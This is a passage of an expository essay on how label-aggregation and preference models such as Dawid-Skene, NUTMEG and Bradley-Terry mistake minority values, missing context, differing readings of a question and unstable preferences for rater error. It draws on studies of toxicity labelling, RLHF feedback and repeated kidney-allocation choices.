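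Since Ruth and Sam agree on 60% of the posts and disagree on 40%, their correlation is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Ruth's correlation with Tom is also 0.2, and the correlation between Sam and Tom is 1. The three-rater formula then gives

Ruth: a² = 0.2 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.04, so a = 0.2 and her accuracy is 60%

Sam and Tom: a² = 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1, so a = 1 and their accuracy is 100%

Ruth has answered every question correctly by her own standards. Her 60% is the share of posts on which she agrees with the other two raters.

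Uma, who shares Ruth's values, takes Tom's place. Ruth and Uma's answers have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.2 with Sam's. The formula now gives Ruth and Uma an estimated accuracy of 100% and Sam 60%, and the recovered labels change on 40% of the posts, although neither Ruth nor Sam has changed any answers. This would not happen with dog photos. If the raters' errors are independent, Ruth's estimated accuracy at spotting dogs stays the same whoever the other raters are, apart from sampling error.

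The three raters may also all hold different values. If each pair disagrees on 40% of the posts, all three correlations are 0.2, so a² = 0.2 and each rater's estimated accuracy is 72%. All three would look mediocre to the requester. Because their estimated accuracies are equal, the recovered label is the majority vote. Each rater would reject a fifth of these labels, so the recovered "truth" reflects a set of values that none of them holds.

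### Seven raters against three

Real raters sometimes make mistakes, so the raters in the next crowd do too. Seven of its ten raters belong to one camp and three to another. Each rater gives their camp's answer 95% of the time. The camps hold opposite settled answers on 40% of the posts, so these posts are contested items.

The hidden class that fits the ratings best is the larger camp's view, because seven raters follow it closely. Their fitted accuracy is about 95%. The three dissenters match that view 95% of the time on uncontested posts, but on contested posts they match it only when they slip. Their fitted accuracy is therefore about

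0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

The model weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right. For a member of the larger camp this is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, and for a dissenter it is ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36, so a vote from the larger camp counts about eight times as much. When everyone votes with their camp on a contested post, the log-odds in favour of the larger camp's answer are

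7 × 2.94 − 3 × 0.36 ≈ 19.5

The model gives the larger camp's answer odds of about 300 million to one, on a post where 30% of the raters hold the opposite view. If two of the seven raters in the larger camp vote the other way by mistake, the raw vote is tied at five against five, but the log-odds are still 7.7, or more than 2,000 to one for the larger camp's answer.

The model gives the dissenters' labels less weight as their values move further from the majority's. If the two camps disagreed on only 10% of posts, the three dissenters would have an accuracy of 86%. If they disagreed on 50%, the dissenters' accuracy would be no better than chance, and the model would give their labels no weight. At 70% disagreement, their accuracy would fall to 32%, and the model would treat a dissenter's "acceptable" label as evidence that the post is unacceptable.

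With five raters in each camp, the model has two equally good solutions. One gives the first camp an accuracy of 95% and the second 59%, and the other reverses the figures. A few random errors in the data would determine which solution the EM algorithm reaches. Assuming that raters do better than chance doesn't rule out either solution, because every rater does so in both.

### Where the certainty comes from

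The certainty comes from assuming that raters' errors are independent, which is false in this crowd. If the larger camp's view is the truth, each of the three dissenters is wrong on 41% of the posts. Independent errors would make all three wrong together on about 7% of the posts (0.41³), but they are all "wrong" together on 34%, because they apply the same values to contested posts.

Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. More data doesn't fix this. Extra posts would only estimate the 59% more precisely, and a split of 70 raters against 30 would raise the log-odds on a contested post from 19.5 to 195.

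An analyst could detect the problem by checking the fit. The fitted accuracies imply a correlation of about 0.03 between two dissenters, but the actual correlation is 0.81. This check is impossible with only three raters, because the formula uses all three correlations, leaving none to test against.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) shows that when all raters aim at one truth and err independently, the table of their covariances has rank one, apart from its diagonal. This means that, ignoring the diagonal, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. If some of the raters aim at a target of their own, the rank rises to two. The paper calls that group a malicious cartel and gives a junta as an example. The equations depend only on how closely each rater follows a target and how the two targets are related, so a community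 with its own values would produce the same table as a conspiracy.

They also simulated 100 classifiers, 33 of them in a cartel that shared a target unrelated to the truth. EM, started from the majority vote, sometimes got stuck at a solution with low accuracy. Their own method, which weights raters by the main pattern in the covariance table, did much better and can remove the influence of a small cartel entirely. A requester wants this if the 33 are cheating, but if they are a religious minority judging jokes about religion, the method excludes their judgements more effectively than EM does.

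A small group of raters who follow their target consistently can set the "truth" for a larger group who follow theirs less consistently. Of two unrelated targets, the one that dominates the table has followers with the larger total of (2p − 1)², where p is how often a rater follows the target. Three raters who follow their target 95% of the time total 2.43, while seven who follow theirs 70% of the time total 1.12.

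### A separate truth for each group

If the dissenters vote alike because they share a standard, a modeller can give each group its own standard. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that does this. It extends MACE, a 2013 relative of the Dawid-Skene model. In MACE, a rater either gives the true label or "spams".

NUTMEG gives each item i a separate hidden true label Tᵢₖ for each group k. Each rater j has a competence θⱼ, the probability of not spamming on a given item. A rater who isn't spamming gives their own group's true label, while a spamming rater answers from a personal habit, such as clicking "acceptable" nine times in ten regardless of the post. "Spam" here covers every departure from the group's label, including honest mistakes. The fitting procedure estimates the labels, competences and habits together from the ratings and each rater's group. In the crowd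 of seven and three, disagreeing with the seven would no longer lower the three dissenters' competence scores.

Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated ratings, where they knew every rater's true opinion. They created 150 raters, assigned 80% to a majority and 20% to a minority, and had them choose between two labels for each of 500 items. The two groups held opposite opinions on a chosen share of the items, anywhere from none to all. Raters spammed, or answered at random, at an average rate of between 0 and 25%. Each item kept only five ratings, as in a typical crowdsourcing job.

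NUTMEG was compared with majority voting, the Dawid-Skene model, MACE and two other methods that had done well in an earlier survey. All five recovered the majority's opinions accurately, but their accuracy for the minority fell steadily as the share of divisive items rose, which is unavoidable for any method that returns one label per item. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups and was at least as accurate as the other methods for the majority. It was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because there were few minority ratings. With five ratings per item and a 20% minority, about a third of the items get no minority rating, and the model must infer the minority's label from other items on which the majority answered the same way.

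In the simulation, the correlation between raters' estimated and true competence averaged 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. Ivey and colleagues warn that someone using a traditional model could conclude that they had hired poor raters when the raters were good but disagreed.

In a second simulation they fixed the spam rate at 10% and the share of divisive items at 20%, and varied the size of the minority and the number of ratings per item. NUTMEG recovered the minority's opinions with the following accuracy:

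| Minority's share of raters | 3 ratings per item | 5 ratings per item | 15 ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 89% |
| 20% | 74% | 85% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 100% |

The two groups agreed on 80% of the items, so perfectly predicting the majority's opinions would also have predicted the minority's 80% of the time. NUTMEG did worse than this baseline for a 10% minority with three or five ratings per item. Estimating a separate truth for each group is only an improvement if enough members of the group have rated the items. Ivey and colleagues therefore advise collecting ratings so that each group is sufficiently represented, or leaving out items that too few members have seen.

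The NUTMEG experiments on real data used POPQUORN, a collection of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records the raters' age, gender, race and education. NUTMEG was run once for each of these ways of grouping the raters, and language models were trained on the resulting group labels. The models' predictions were then compared with the answers of different raters from the same groups. On politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to those answers than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or the raw ratings, except when race defined the groups. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

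The offensiveness result points to the model's main weakness. When Ivey and colleagues read the examples, they found that some raters object to any vulgar language, even in a compliment, and others don't. Age or gender may not separate these raters. NUTMEG needs someone to supply the groups, and it still assumes that each item has one true label within a group, which every member would give if they tried. If a requester sorted raters by gender when they really differed over swearing, each group would contain both kinds of rater, and NUTMEG would score the smaller faction in each as spammers.

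Better groups might not be enough. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' gender and race affected their ratings of toxicity and hate speech. It also constructed every possible grouping of the raters and found some polarisation that no grouping could explain. To that extent, no list of groups would satisfy NUTMEG's assumption, whether the groups came from a questionnaire or from the ratings themselves.

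### Irrational raters

Dissent can also look like incompetence when raters compare two AI replies. Researchers often add a term for the rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of this kind of training, give the common form:

P(rater prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The scores sᵢ and sⱼ are the same for everyone, but β varies by rater. A rater with a high β nearly always picks the reply with the higher score, while one with β = 0 picks at random. Researchers call β "rationality" and interpret it as reliability or expertise.

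Suppose the shared scores of the two replies in each pair always differ by 2. A rater with β = 1 picks the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time. Another rater is just as decisive but has different values, and prefers the lower-scoring reply on 40% of the pairs. This rater picks the higher-scoring reply on about 58% of the pairs (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12). The β that fits these choices is about 0.15, the same as for a rater who has the majority's values but guesses most of the time.

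*The Expertise Problem* (2022) defines expertise as a teacher's ability to judge reliably by "their underlying preferences", so a teacher who consistently disagreed with the others would count as an expert. But its equation uses a single reward for all teachers, and the learner's goal is to do well on one "ground-truth reward function". *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) gives each teacher a different β and assumes that the learner knows them all in advance. The learner therefore doesn't have to estimate β from disagreement, but whoever supplies the β values still has to know which teachers are unreliable and which have different preferences.

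Liu and colleagues criticise giving each rater a single β for every subject, since people may be reliable on some prompts and not on others, and they describe models that let β vary by type of prompt. With value judgements, these models would still mislabel disagreement as unreliability, but for specific types of prompt. A rater who disagrees with the majority about religious jokes would get a low β for religious jokes. Liu and colleagues also say that statisticians must first decide what to estimate, for example an average, a score for each subgroup or a score for each person. Anyone who uses a model with one set of scores and a β for each rater has already made that decision.

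If β can be negative, the learner can reverse a rater's choices as well as ignore them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses such a parameter, called trust, to teach simulated robots from several experts' comparisons. Trust in an expert rises if their choices agree with the reward the system has learned so far and falls if they don't. If an expert's choices consistently oppose that reward, trust falls below zero and the system treats their vote for one option as a vote for the other.

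The model fits the data equally well if the reward and every rater's trust change sign together, as with the classes in the Dawid-Skene model. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method resolves this ambiguity by majority. They tested every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a simulated panel of ten. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, did no better than chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the reversed reward when adversarial experts outnumbered reliable ones. Relying on the majority is reasonable when a robot has to open a door, because whether the door opened is a matter of fact. On a question of values, the same procedure would treat the smaller side as adversarial. But people rarely disagree about almost everything, so a dissenting rater is more likely to end up with a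 trust near zero than a negative one.

### Telling dissent from bad work

These models would do less harm if their users had another way to tell minority opinions from noise. Kapania and Taylor (2023), in *Annotator Diversity in Data Practices*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed 44. Many had a subtle understanding of rater diversity but rarely designed data collection around it. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the study also found that practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from "noise" that departed from the instructions.

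Automatic filters have the same problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) uses two data sets whose collectors had kept the answers of known spammers, identified partly by attention checks. In one, 123 raters judged 350 items for harmful language, and the other is a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers ranked the raters separately by MACE's competence score, by average agreement with others, and by CrowdTruth, a score that penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters and checked who they were.

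The filters often removed people who disagreed and left the spammers in. On the survey, none of the filters classified raters more accurately than a rule that removed nobody. Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, which made their answers less random than those of genuine raters. Repeating one answer can also produce a high agreement score. If the majority accepts 65% of posts, a worker who always clicks "acceptable" agrees with it 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the conscientious dissenters in the crowd of seven and three. Removing more than about 5% of the raters moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters. The sample is small because only two of the 22 data sets that the researchers considered were suitable.

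Much of the dissent that a majority vote discards seems to be sincere. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined minority labels in two data sets, one of them about sexism, and an expert and a language model judged most of these labels to be valid points of view. The test accepted any label that someone could explain and justify, which is a generous standard, and the expert was in effect one more rater. Some raters also dissent more than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) analysed eight tasks and found that for many of them the majority vote reflected some raters' perspectives better than others'. On those tasks, a score based on agreement would give lower ranks to the raters whose perspectives the vote reflected less well.

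*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania et al., 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and criticises the habit of treating raters as "noisy sensors" whose differences need cleaning away. The papers describe workers who hide their own views and guess what the requester wants, because they may not be paid for an unusual answer. Some of the ratings that reach the model therefore come from people who disagreed but chose not to say so.

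## Judgements that depend on unrecorded context

Two raters can share values, read a post carefully and still label it differently because they imagine different circumstances around it. "I'm going to kill you" is a joke from a friend who has just lost a board game and a threat from a stranger. If the data set contains only those words, one rater may picture the friend and another the stranger. They might agree if they saw the rest of the conversation.

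Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the recorded data. It may be the item's situation or the rater's. For example, someone who has just lost their savings may judge investment advice differently from someone who hasn't. Raters may also read the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to another. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 works on disagreement in *Beyond Consensus* and sort its sources similarly, into the data, the task and the rater. They find that existing models neglect the data and the task. A model with terms only for raters will tend to attribute the effects of missing context to the raters too.

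### Why a blurred photo is different

Missing information also causes trouble with class labels. Raters may have to guess whether a blurred photo shows a dog, but a sharper copy would show which guesses were wrong. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes a similar language task, in which raters decide how two passages are connected, for instance whether one event caused the other, with only a sentence or two of surrounding text. They disagreed partly because each assumed a different wider story. When the passages come from a novel, the rest of the book would often settle the question.

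A forum post can also be like the blurred photo, since one particular person sent it to another and their earlier messages may show that it was a joke. But a company that trains a filter on the label will use that filter on the same words from other people. The words alone have no single right label, because they are acceptable from a friend and unacceptable from a stranger. A moral realist can accept this, since the cruelty of a remark may depend on who says it to whom.

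The same chatbot advice can go to many people, and a judgement of its safety can depend on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three AI models to general questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model then scored each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a given profile. Replies that scored about 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The researchers did not validate the AI judge against human ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

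People might supply the missing context themselves when they ask for advice. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either the facts people said they would be most likely to mention or those professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice fully closed the gap. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) compares safety scores for real conversations with and without a user profile. In four of its examples, the score falls from the top of the scale to the bottom when the judge has the profile, in some cases because generic advice was medically unsuitable for that person.

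### Showing raters the conversation

Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, measured how much labels change when raters see the messages before a post. Mechanical Turk workers judged 8,018 tweets as abusive or not, once with the earlier tweets in the thread and once, about three months later, without them. Each time, three workers from the same pool judged each tweet, and the majority answer became its label. The share labelled abusive was 18% without the thread and 10% with it. In one thread, a user announces a phone call to someone who has ignored an email, and another user replies, with a swear word, that they are hanging up now. The reply looks hostile on its own, but in the thread it is a joke about the call.

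Raters relied heavily on swearing as a sign of abuse when they couldn't see the threads. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 when they saw single tweets and 0.39 when they saw the conversation. With the conversation visible, raters labelled 12% of tweets with one earlier message as abusive, compared with 6% of those with six or more. Part of that difference was already present when they saw only single tweets, when the figures were 20% and 14%.

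Some labels would have changed anyway, because raters make mistakes. But random mistakes alone should have changed about as many labels in each direction, and Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) report in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* that 81% of the changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One author read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, about 12% of the total by their count, to find out why. This author judged that raters had needed the context for 55% of them and had made a mistake in one of the two rounds for another 31%. The remaining 14% were unclear even with the thread. By this one person's judgement, context changed the label of about 7% of all the tweets.

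Other experiments found smaller effects. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, showed raters 10,000 comments from news sites, each with the comment it answered, and compared their ratings with earlier ones from raters who had seen the comments alone. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for 10%, but the yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7%. Their example of a misleading comment is "Keep the hell out", which answers a question about the title of a film. Different people rated the comments in the two conditions, so some of the changes may have come from the raters rather than the context.

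In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Only one group saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. On balance, context made comments look worse: the groups' labels differed on 13 comments, and nine of those were toxic only to the group with context. "Great argument!" is friendly on its own, but sounds sarcastic after a comment that calls someone "inherently stupid". Showing workers more of the discussion didn't help, because in early trials they tended to ignore it.

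Context can move ratings either way, so a requester can't correct for its absence by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The requester also can't assume that an AI labeller will use context as people do. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used data from Xenos and colleagues to measure how much more often a reply is rated toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. The ratio was 2.48 for raters who saw each comment alone and 3.36 for raters who saw the exchange. For all seven language models they tested, the link was weaker when the model was given the earlier comment.

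Even a full thread may not reveal the relationship between two people. People accept cruel remarks about their weight from a parent that would be taboo from a colleague, according to *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) measured such effects in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. They randomly assigned 1,320 Americans to one of ten relationships, such as siblings, strangers, or boss and employee. Each person rated how wrong the same 12 acts, including walking away from someone who is crying, would be within that relationship.

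A separate group of 423 people had rated how far each relationship should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Those expectations alone explained 30% of the variance in the wrongness ratings. A model that also included how common each act was and how specifically it violated one expectation explained 63%. Both figures cover differences between kinds of act as well as between relationships. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the plotted ratings don't look dramatically different across relationships, and attribute this to their choice of mild, everyday acts.

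A rater's judgement can also depend on their relationship to the people involved. In *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, Hao, Liu and Li (2015) asked 65 adults whether they would harm one person to save five strangers. The answers varied depending on whether the one person was a relative, a best friend, someone they disliked, a criminal or a stranger. If a data set recorded only "one person" and "five people", the same rater would seem to give contradictory answers to a single question.

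### Why accurate predictions don't guarantee correct preferences

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model can predict choices well and still be wrong about the preferences behind them. So even if a fitted model predicts the raters' choices well, missing context may have distorted what it infers about their preferences.

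Machine learning fits a model to things in the data, such as which drink a customer bought. The customer's preferences are not in the data, so the modeller adds them as a latent variable between the recorded facts about the customer and the purchase. If the model is well specified, some setting of its parameters matches the real process. Under some technical conditions, fitting the model to predict purchases will then find that setting as the data grow, and the inferred preferences will also be right.

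If the model is misspecified, the parameter values that predict best depend on where the data came from. Steinhardt compares this to fitting a straight line to a curve. For the curve y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 if the data cover x from 0 to 1, and a slope of 5 if they cover x from 2 to 3. Adding a million points from the first range would only make the estimate of 1 more precise. Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model has too little data and fits the noise.

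This problem also applies to preferences. The customer does have preferences, but the variable in the model need not correspond to them. Modellers often call this variable the utility function, meaning a numerical score for how much a person values each option, but Steinhardt argues that calling it that "does not make it so". The person's real preferences might not even fit the form of a utility function.

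Steinhardt's example is a customer who prefers cold drinks on warm days, in a data set that doesn't record the temperature. This can bias the inferred preferences in three ways:

1. The model may give the credit to something else that varies with temperature. If people often buy sunglasses and cold drinks on the same days, it may treat sunglasses as a sign of a taste for cold drinks, and predict badly for someone who buys them for a ski trip.
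2. The model may become less certain about the customer's preferences, to allow for changes that it can't explain.
3. The model may move the utilities of hot and cold drinks closer together, so that random noise can account for the switches.

Here is an example of the third bias, with invented numbers. Suppose the customer's utility for a cold drink is 2 higher than for a hot one on warm days and 2 lower on cool days. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the customer buys a cold drink 88% of the time on warm days and 12% of the time on cool days. If 90% of the recorded days were warm, about 80% of the purchases were cold drinks, and the fitted difference in utility is 1.4. The model predicts new purchases from the same summer very well on average, even though the true difference is 2 or −2 on any given day. In a winter when only 10% of days are warm, the model still predicts that 80% of purchases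 will be cold drinks, but the actual share is about 20%, an error that more receipts from the summer would not reveal.

The same can happen with ratings. In the study by Menini and colleagues, swearing had the same role as the sunglasses. A model trained on labels from raters who hadn't seen the threads could predict more of those labels correctly by treating profanity as abuse, but it would then misjudge friends who swear at each other for fun.

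Steinhardt and Evans give further examples in a follow-up essay. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee. Someone else spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. Yue and Vance prove a similar point about labels. In their data, the crowd's labels show toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of replies. An AI labeller could agree almost perfectly with the crowd on individual comments (a kappa of 0.9) and still find either a rise of 1.65 points per level or a fall of 1.30.

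Steinhardt proposes testing a model's predictions across many counterfactual settings, situations that could have occurred but differ from those in the data. An inferred preference for cold drinks would have to predict what the customer buys in winter or after a price rise. A harm score would have to predict how raters judge the same post when it comes from a friend, comes from a stranger or appears on a children's forum. Steinhardt admits that passing such tests would not prove that the latent variable matches reality, only that it is right about whatever would affect some possible choice. It is also unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes most of the counterfactual settings. Researchers who collect ratings can create at least some of these settings, as Earp and colleagues did by varying the relationship.

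### Objections to Steinhardt's argument

One reader of the essay pointed out in the comments that even a well-specified model can fail in new conditions if it has too little data, and concluded that limited data are to blame rather than misspecification. The data may be too few, or plentiful but not rich enough to determine the latent variable. In the cold drinks example, this seems to be the same problem as misspecification, because recording the temperature would both make the data richer and let the modeller write down a correct model. Under either description, the shop needs a different kind of data rather than more of the same kind.

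Another reader thought Steinhardt was describing ordinary overfitting. This is a fair criticism of one example in the essay, a correlation between margarine consumption and divorce rates that is almost certainly a coincidence. It doesn't apply to the straight line, which fails no matter how many data points there are.

A third reader replied that a capable learner would try other models until one fitted, rather than keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve. That works when the mistake shows in the data. For example, a learner with dated receipts could notice that sales of cold drinks cluster on certain days and suspect a hidden cause. A single post with one rating from each of five strangers gives it much less evidence. The raters may have imagined different senders, or they may hold different values, and both explanations can fit the ratings equally well.

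One commenter didn't see how the proposed remedy, counterfactuals, gets around misspecification, since predictions about other settings also need a correctly specified model. This is a good reason to doubt that a modeller can calculate the right counterfactual answers from the original data. But if researchers create a new setting and collect ratings in it, a wrong prediction will reveal a problem regardless of which model made it.

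### When "helpful" means different things

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One reply explains the rules for claiming benefits, another offers sympathy, and a third suggests something to do that afternoon. Asked which reply is most helpful, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the first, one who takes it to mean supportive the second, and one who takes it to mean actionable the third. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use these three readings to explain measurement non-invariance. A question is invariant if it measures the same thing in every group of people who answer it. The question about helpfulness is not invariant here, because each rater judges the replies by a different quality.

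All three raters may be perfectly consistent, each making the same choice as before, for the same reason, if asked again a month later. A repeat test can expose people who answer at random or react to small changes in wording, but these raters would pass it.

The requester still needs to know why raters disagree, because the remedies differ. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, if the raters have different values, it may make sense to give different users different replies. If they read the question differently, the requester should improve the question, for example by asking about information, support and practicality separately. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models what a rater means to answer as μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is shared by all raters of item j and δᵢⱼ is rater i's stable departure from it. This separates what raters mean from their mistakes in expressing it. But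 δ covers differences in interpretation as well as in values, so the requester can't tell from a large δ which remedy to use.

Adding a little explanation to the instructions may not be enough. Sang and Stanton describe a study by Ross and colleagues in which raters who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partly towards it, but agreed very little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29). Balagopalan and colleagues told their feature group the purpose of the question. The group's labels for meals and pets did not change significantly, and the share of forum comments on which it differed significantly from the rule group rose from about 4% to 10%.

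Differential item functioning analysis, which psychologists developed to find test questions that work differently for different groups, can detect non-invariance. Suppose nurses and engineers rate 100 chatbot replies for helpfulness. An analyst matches nurses with engineers who give the same average rating, to control for overall generosity, and compares their ratings of each reply. If the nurses consistently rate sympathetic replies higher than the matched engineers do, those replies function differently in the two groups. The method needs many items and some information about the raters. It may miss differences between people who want information and people who want support if both professions contain the same mixture of them.

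Factor analysis across groups checks whether related questions reflect the same underlying dimensions in each group. Sang and Stanton had 170 raters respond to statements about two posts, such as "This post encourages violence", and compared raters aged 18 to 33 with older ones. The two groups showed no significant difference in how strongly each statement tracked its dimension or in their baseline answers, but they did differ in the amount of random scatter. Older and younger raters therefore seem to have understood the statements in the same way, although the older group had only about 27 people, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

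A larger data set does show groups responding to different cues. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses 44,813 hate-speech ratings of comments about people of colour. White raters and raters of colour gave high ratings to broadly similar language, but raters of colour were more sensitive to material that depends on context, including quarrels in Spanish within a community. They may have understood "hate speech" differently, or recognised a situation that the white raters didn't know about.

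Statistics can show which items divide the groups, but researchers usually have to talk to the raters to find out why. In a cognitive interview, a rater explains what they took the question to mean and how they reached their answer. A rater who says "I chose this because it tells her when to apply" has probably read "helpful" as informative. Interviewing raters about every item would take too long, but a requester could do it for the few replies where matched groups disagree most.

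## Raters who change their own answers

A rater who explains an answer in an interview today may give a different answer to the same question next week. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that an item's label exists before anyone rates it. For a value judgement that varies from person to person, this would require the answer to be in the rater's mind already.

Requesters have no answer key for whether a forum post is acceptable, but they can ask a rater the same question twice and compare the answers. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check especially for subjective tasks, where raters needn't agree with each other but each should still be consistent. Its authors knew of no earlier work on labelling hate speech that had used it.

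### Four reasons for a changed answer

The simplest reason raters change their answers is that they make mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example of a rater who, because of tiredness or distraction, marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true in one session and false in another. Someone who firmly believes that a threat is unacceptable can also click the wrong button. In both cases, the rater has a settled answer, and one of the two ratings doesn't match it.

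A second possibility is that the rater has a weak but real preference, for example picking reply A over reply B 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a preference and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model represents it as a score gap of 1.1.

The rater may also build the judgement on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of options, so they construct a preference when someone asks, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions are equivalent. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people can also reverse their judgement of which of two acts is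 more moral when the researcher asks in a different way.

Finally, the rater may have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a lot.

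Ghafouri and colleagues represent a rater's hidden preference on a yes-or-no item as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. The recorded response also depends on conditions such as wording, order and timing. A single response isn't enough to tell whether the preference or the conditions produced it, and most data sets of feedback on AI outputs contain only one response per rater and item.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

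Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependants, how much they used to drink and past serious crimes. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

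Every session included the same six pairs of patients, shown once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They designed three pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. A participant's stability on a pair is the share of times they made their more frequent choice, so someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten scores 80%. The minimum is 50%, and someone who chose by coin flip 20 times would score about 59% on average.

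| Study Two pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Participants were far from guessing on the controversial pairs, but a person with 86% stability would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time. Individual stability on these pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only five people were perfectly stable on all six. In Study One, stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 90% and 95% on the other three. Only one of those three really divided the participants.

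These results cover 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, because the researchers left out anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers. If those people were less careful, the figures overstate how consistent the original groups were.

Accidental selections explain little of the instability. In Study Two, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back on fewer than 2% of trials. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either. On the most evenly split pair, participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of features on which the patients differed wasn't a good explanation, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five, as the controversial pairs did.

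The closeness of a decision better explained why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave every feature a weight and every patient a priority score. On the controversial pairs, people were less stable when their scores for the two patients were close (a rank correlation of 0.54 between the gap and stability). The researchers inferred difficulty from these scores rather than asking people how hard each decision felt. The measure is also slightly circular, because answers to the repeated pairs helped to fit the weights, so wavering on a pair pulls its two scores together.

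In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided the circularity by estimating the weights from the pairs that did not repeat. They still found more instability on close calls. Their 404 participants each completed three to five sessions and departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Close calls are consistent with a weak preference, or none, between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent could choose a different patient each day while following a stable strategy. The choice still matters to the patients, though, and a hospital that trained a system on one day's answers could be allocating a kidney based on a choice the rater might have made differently the next day.

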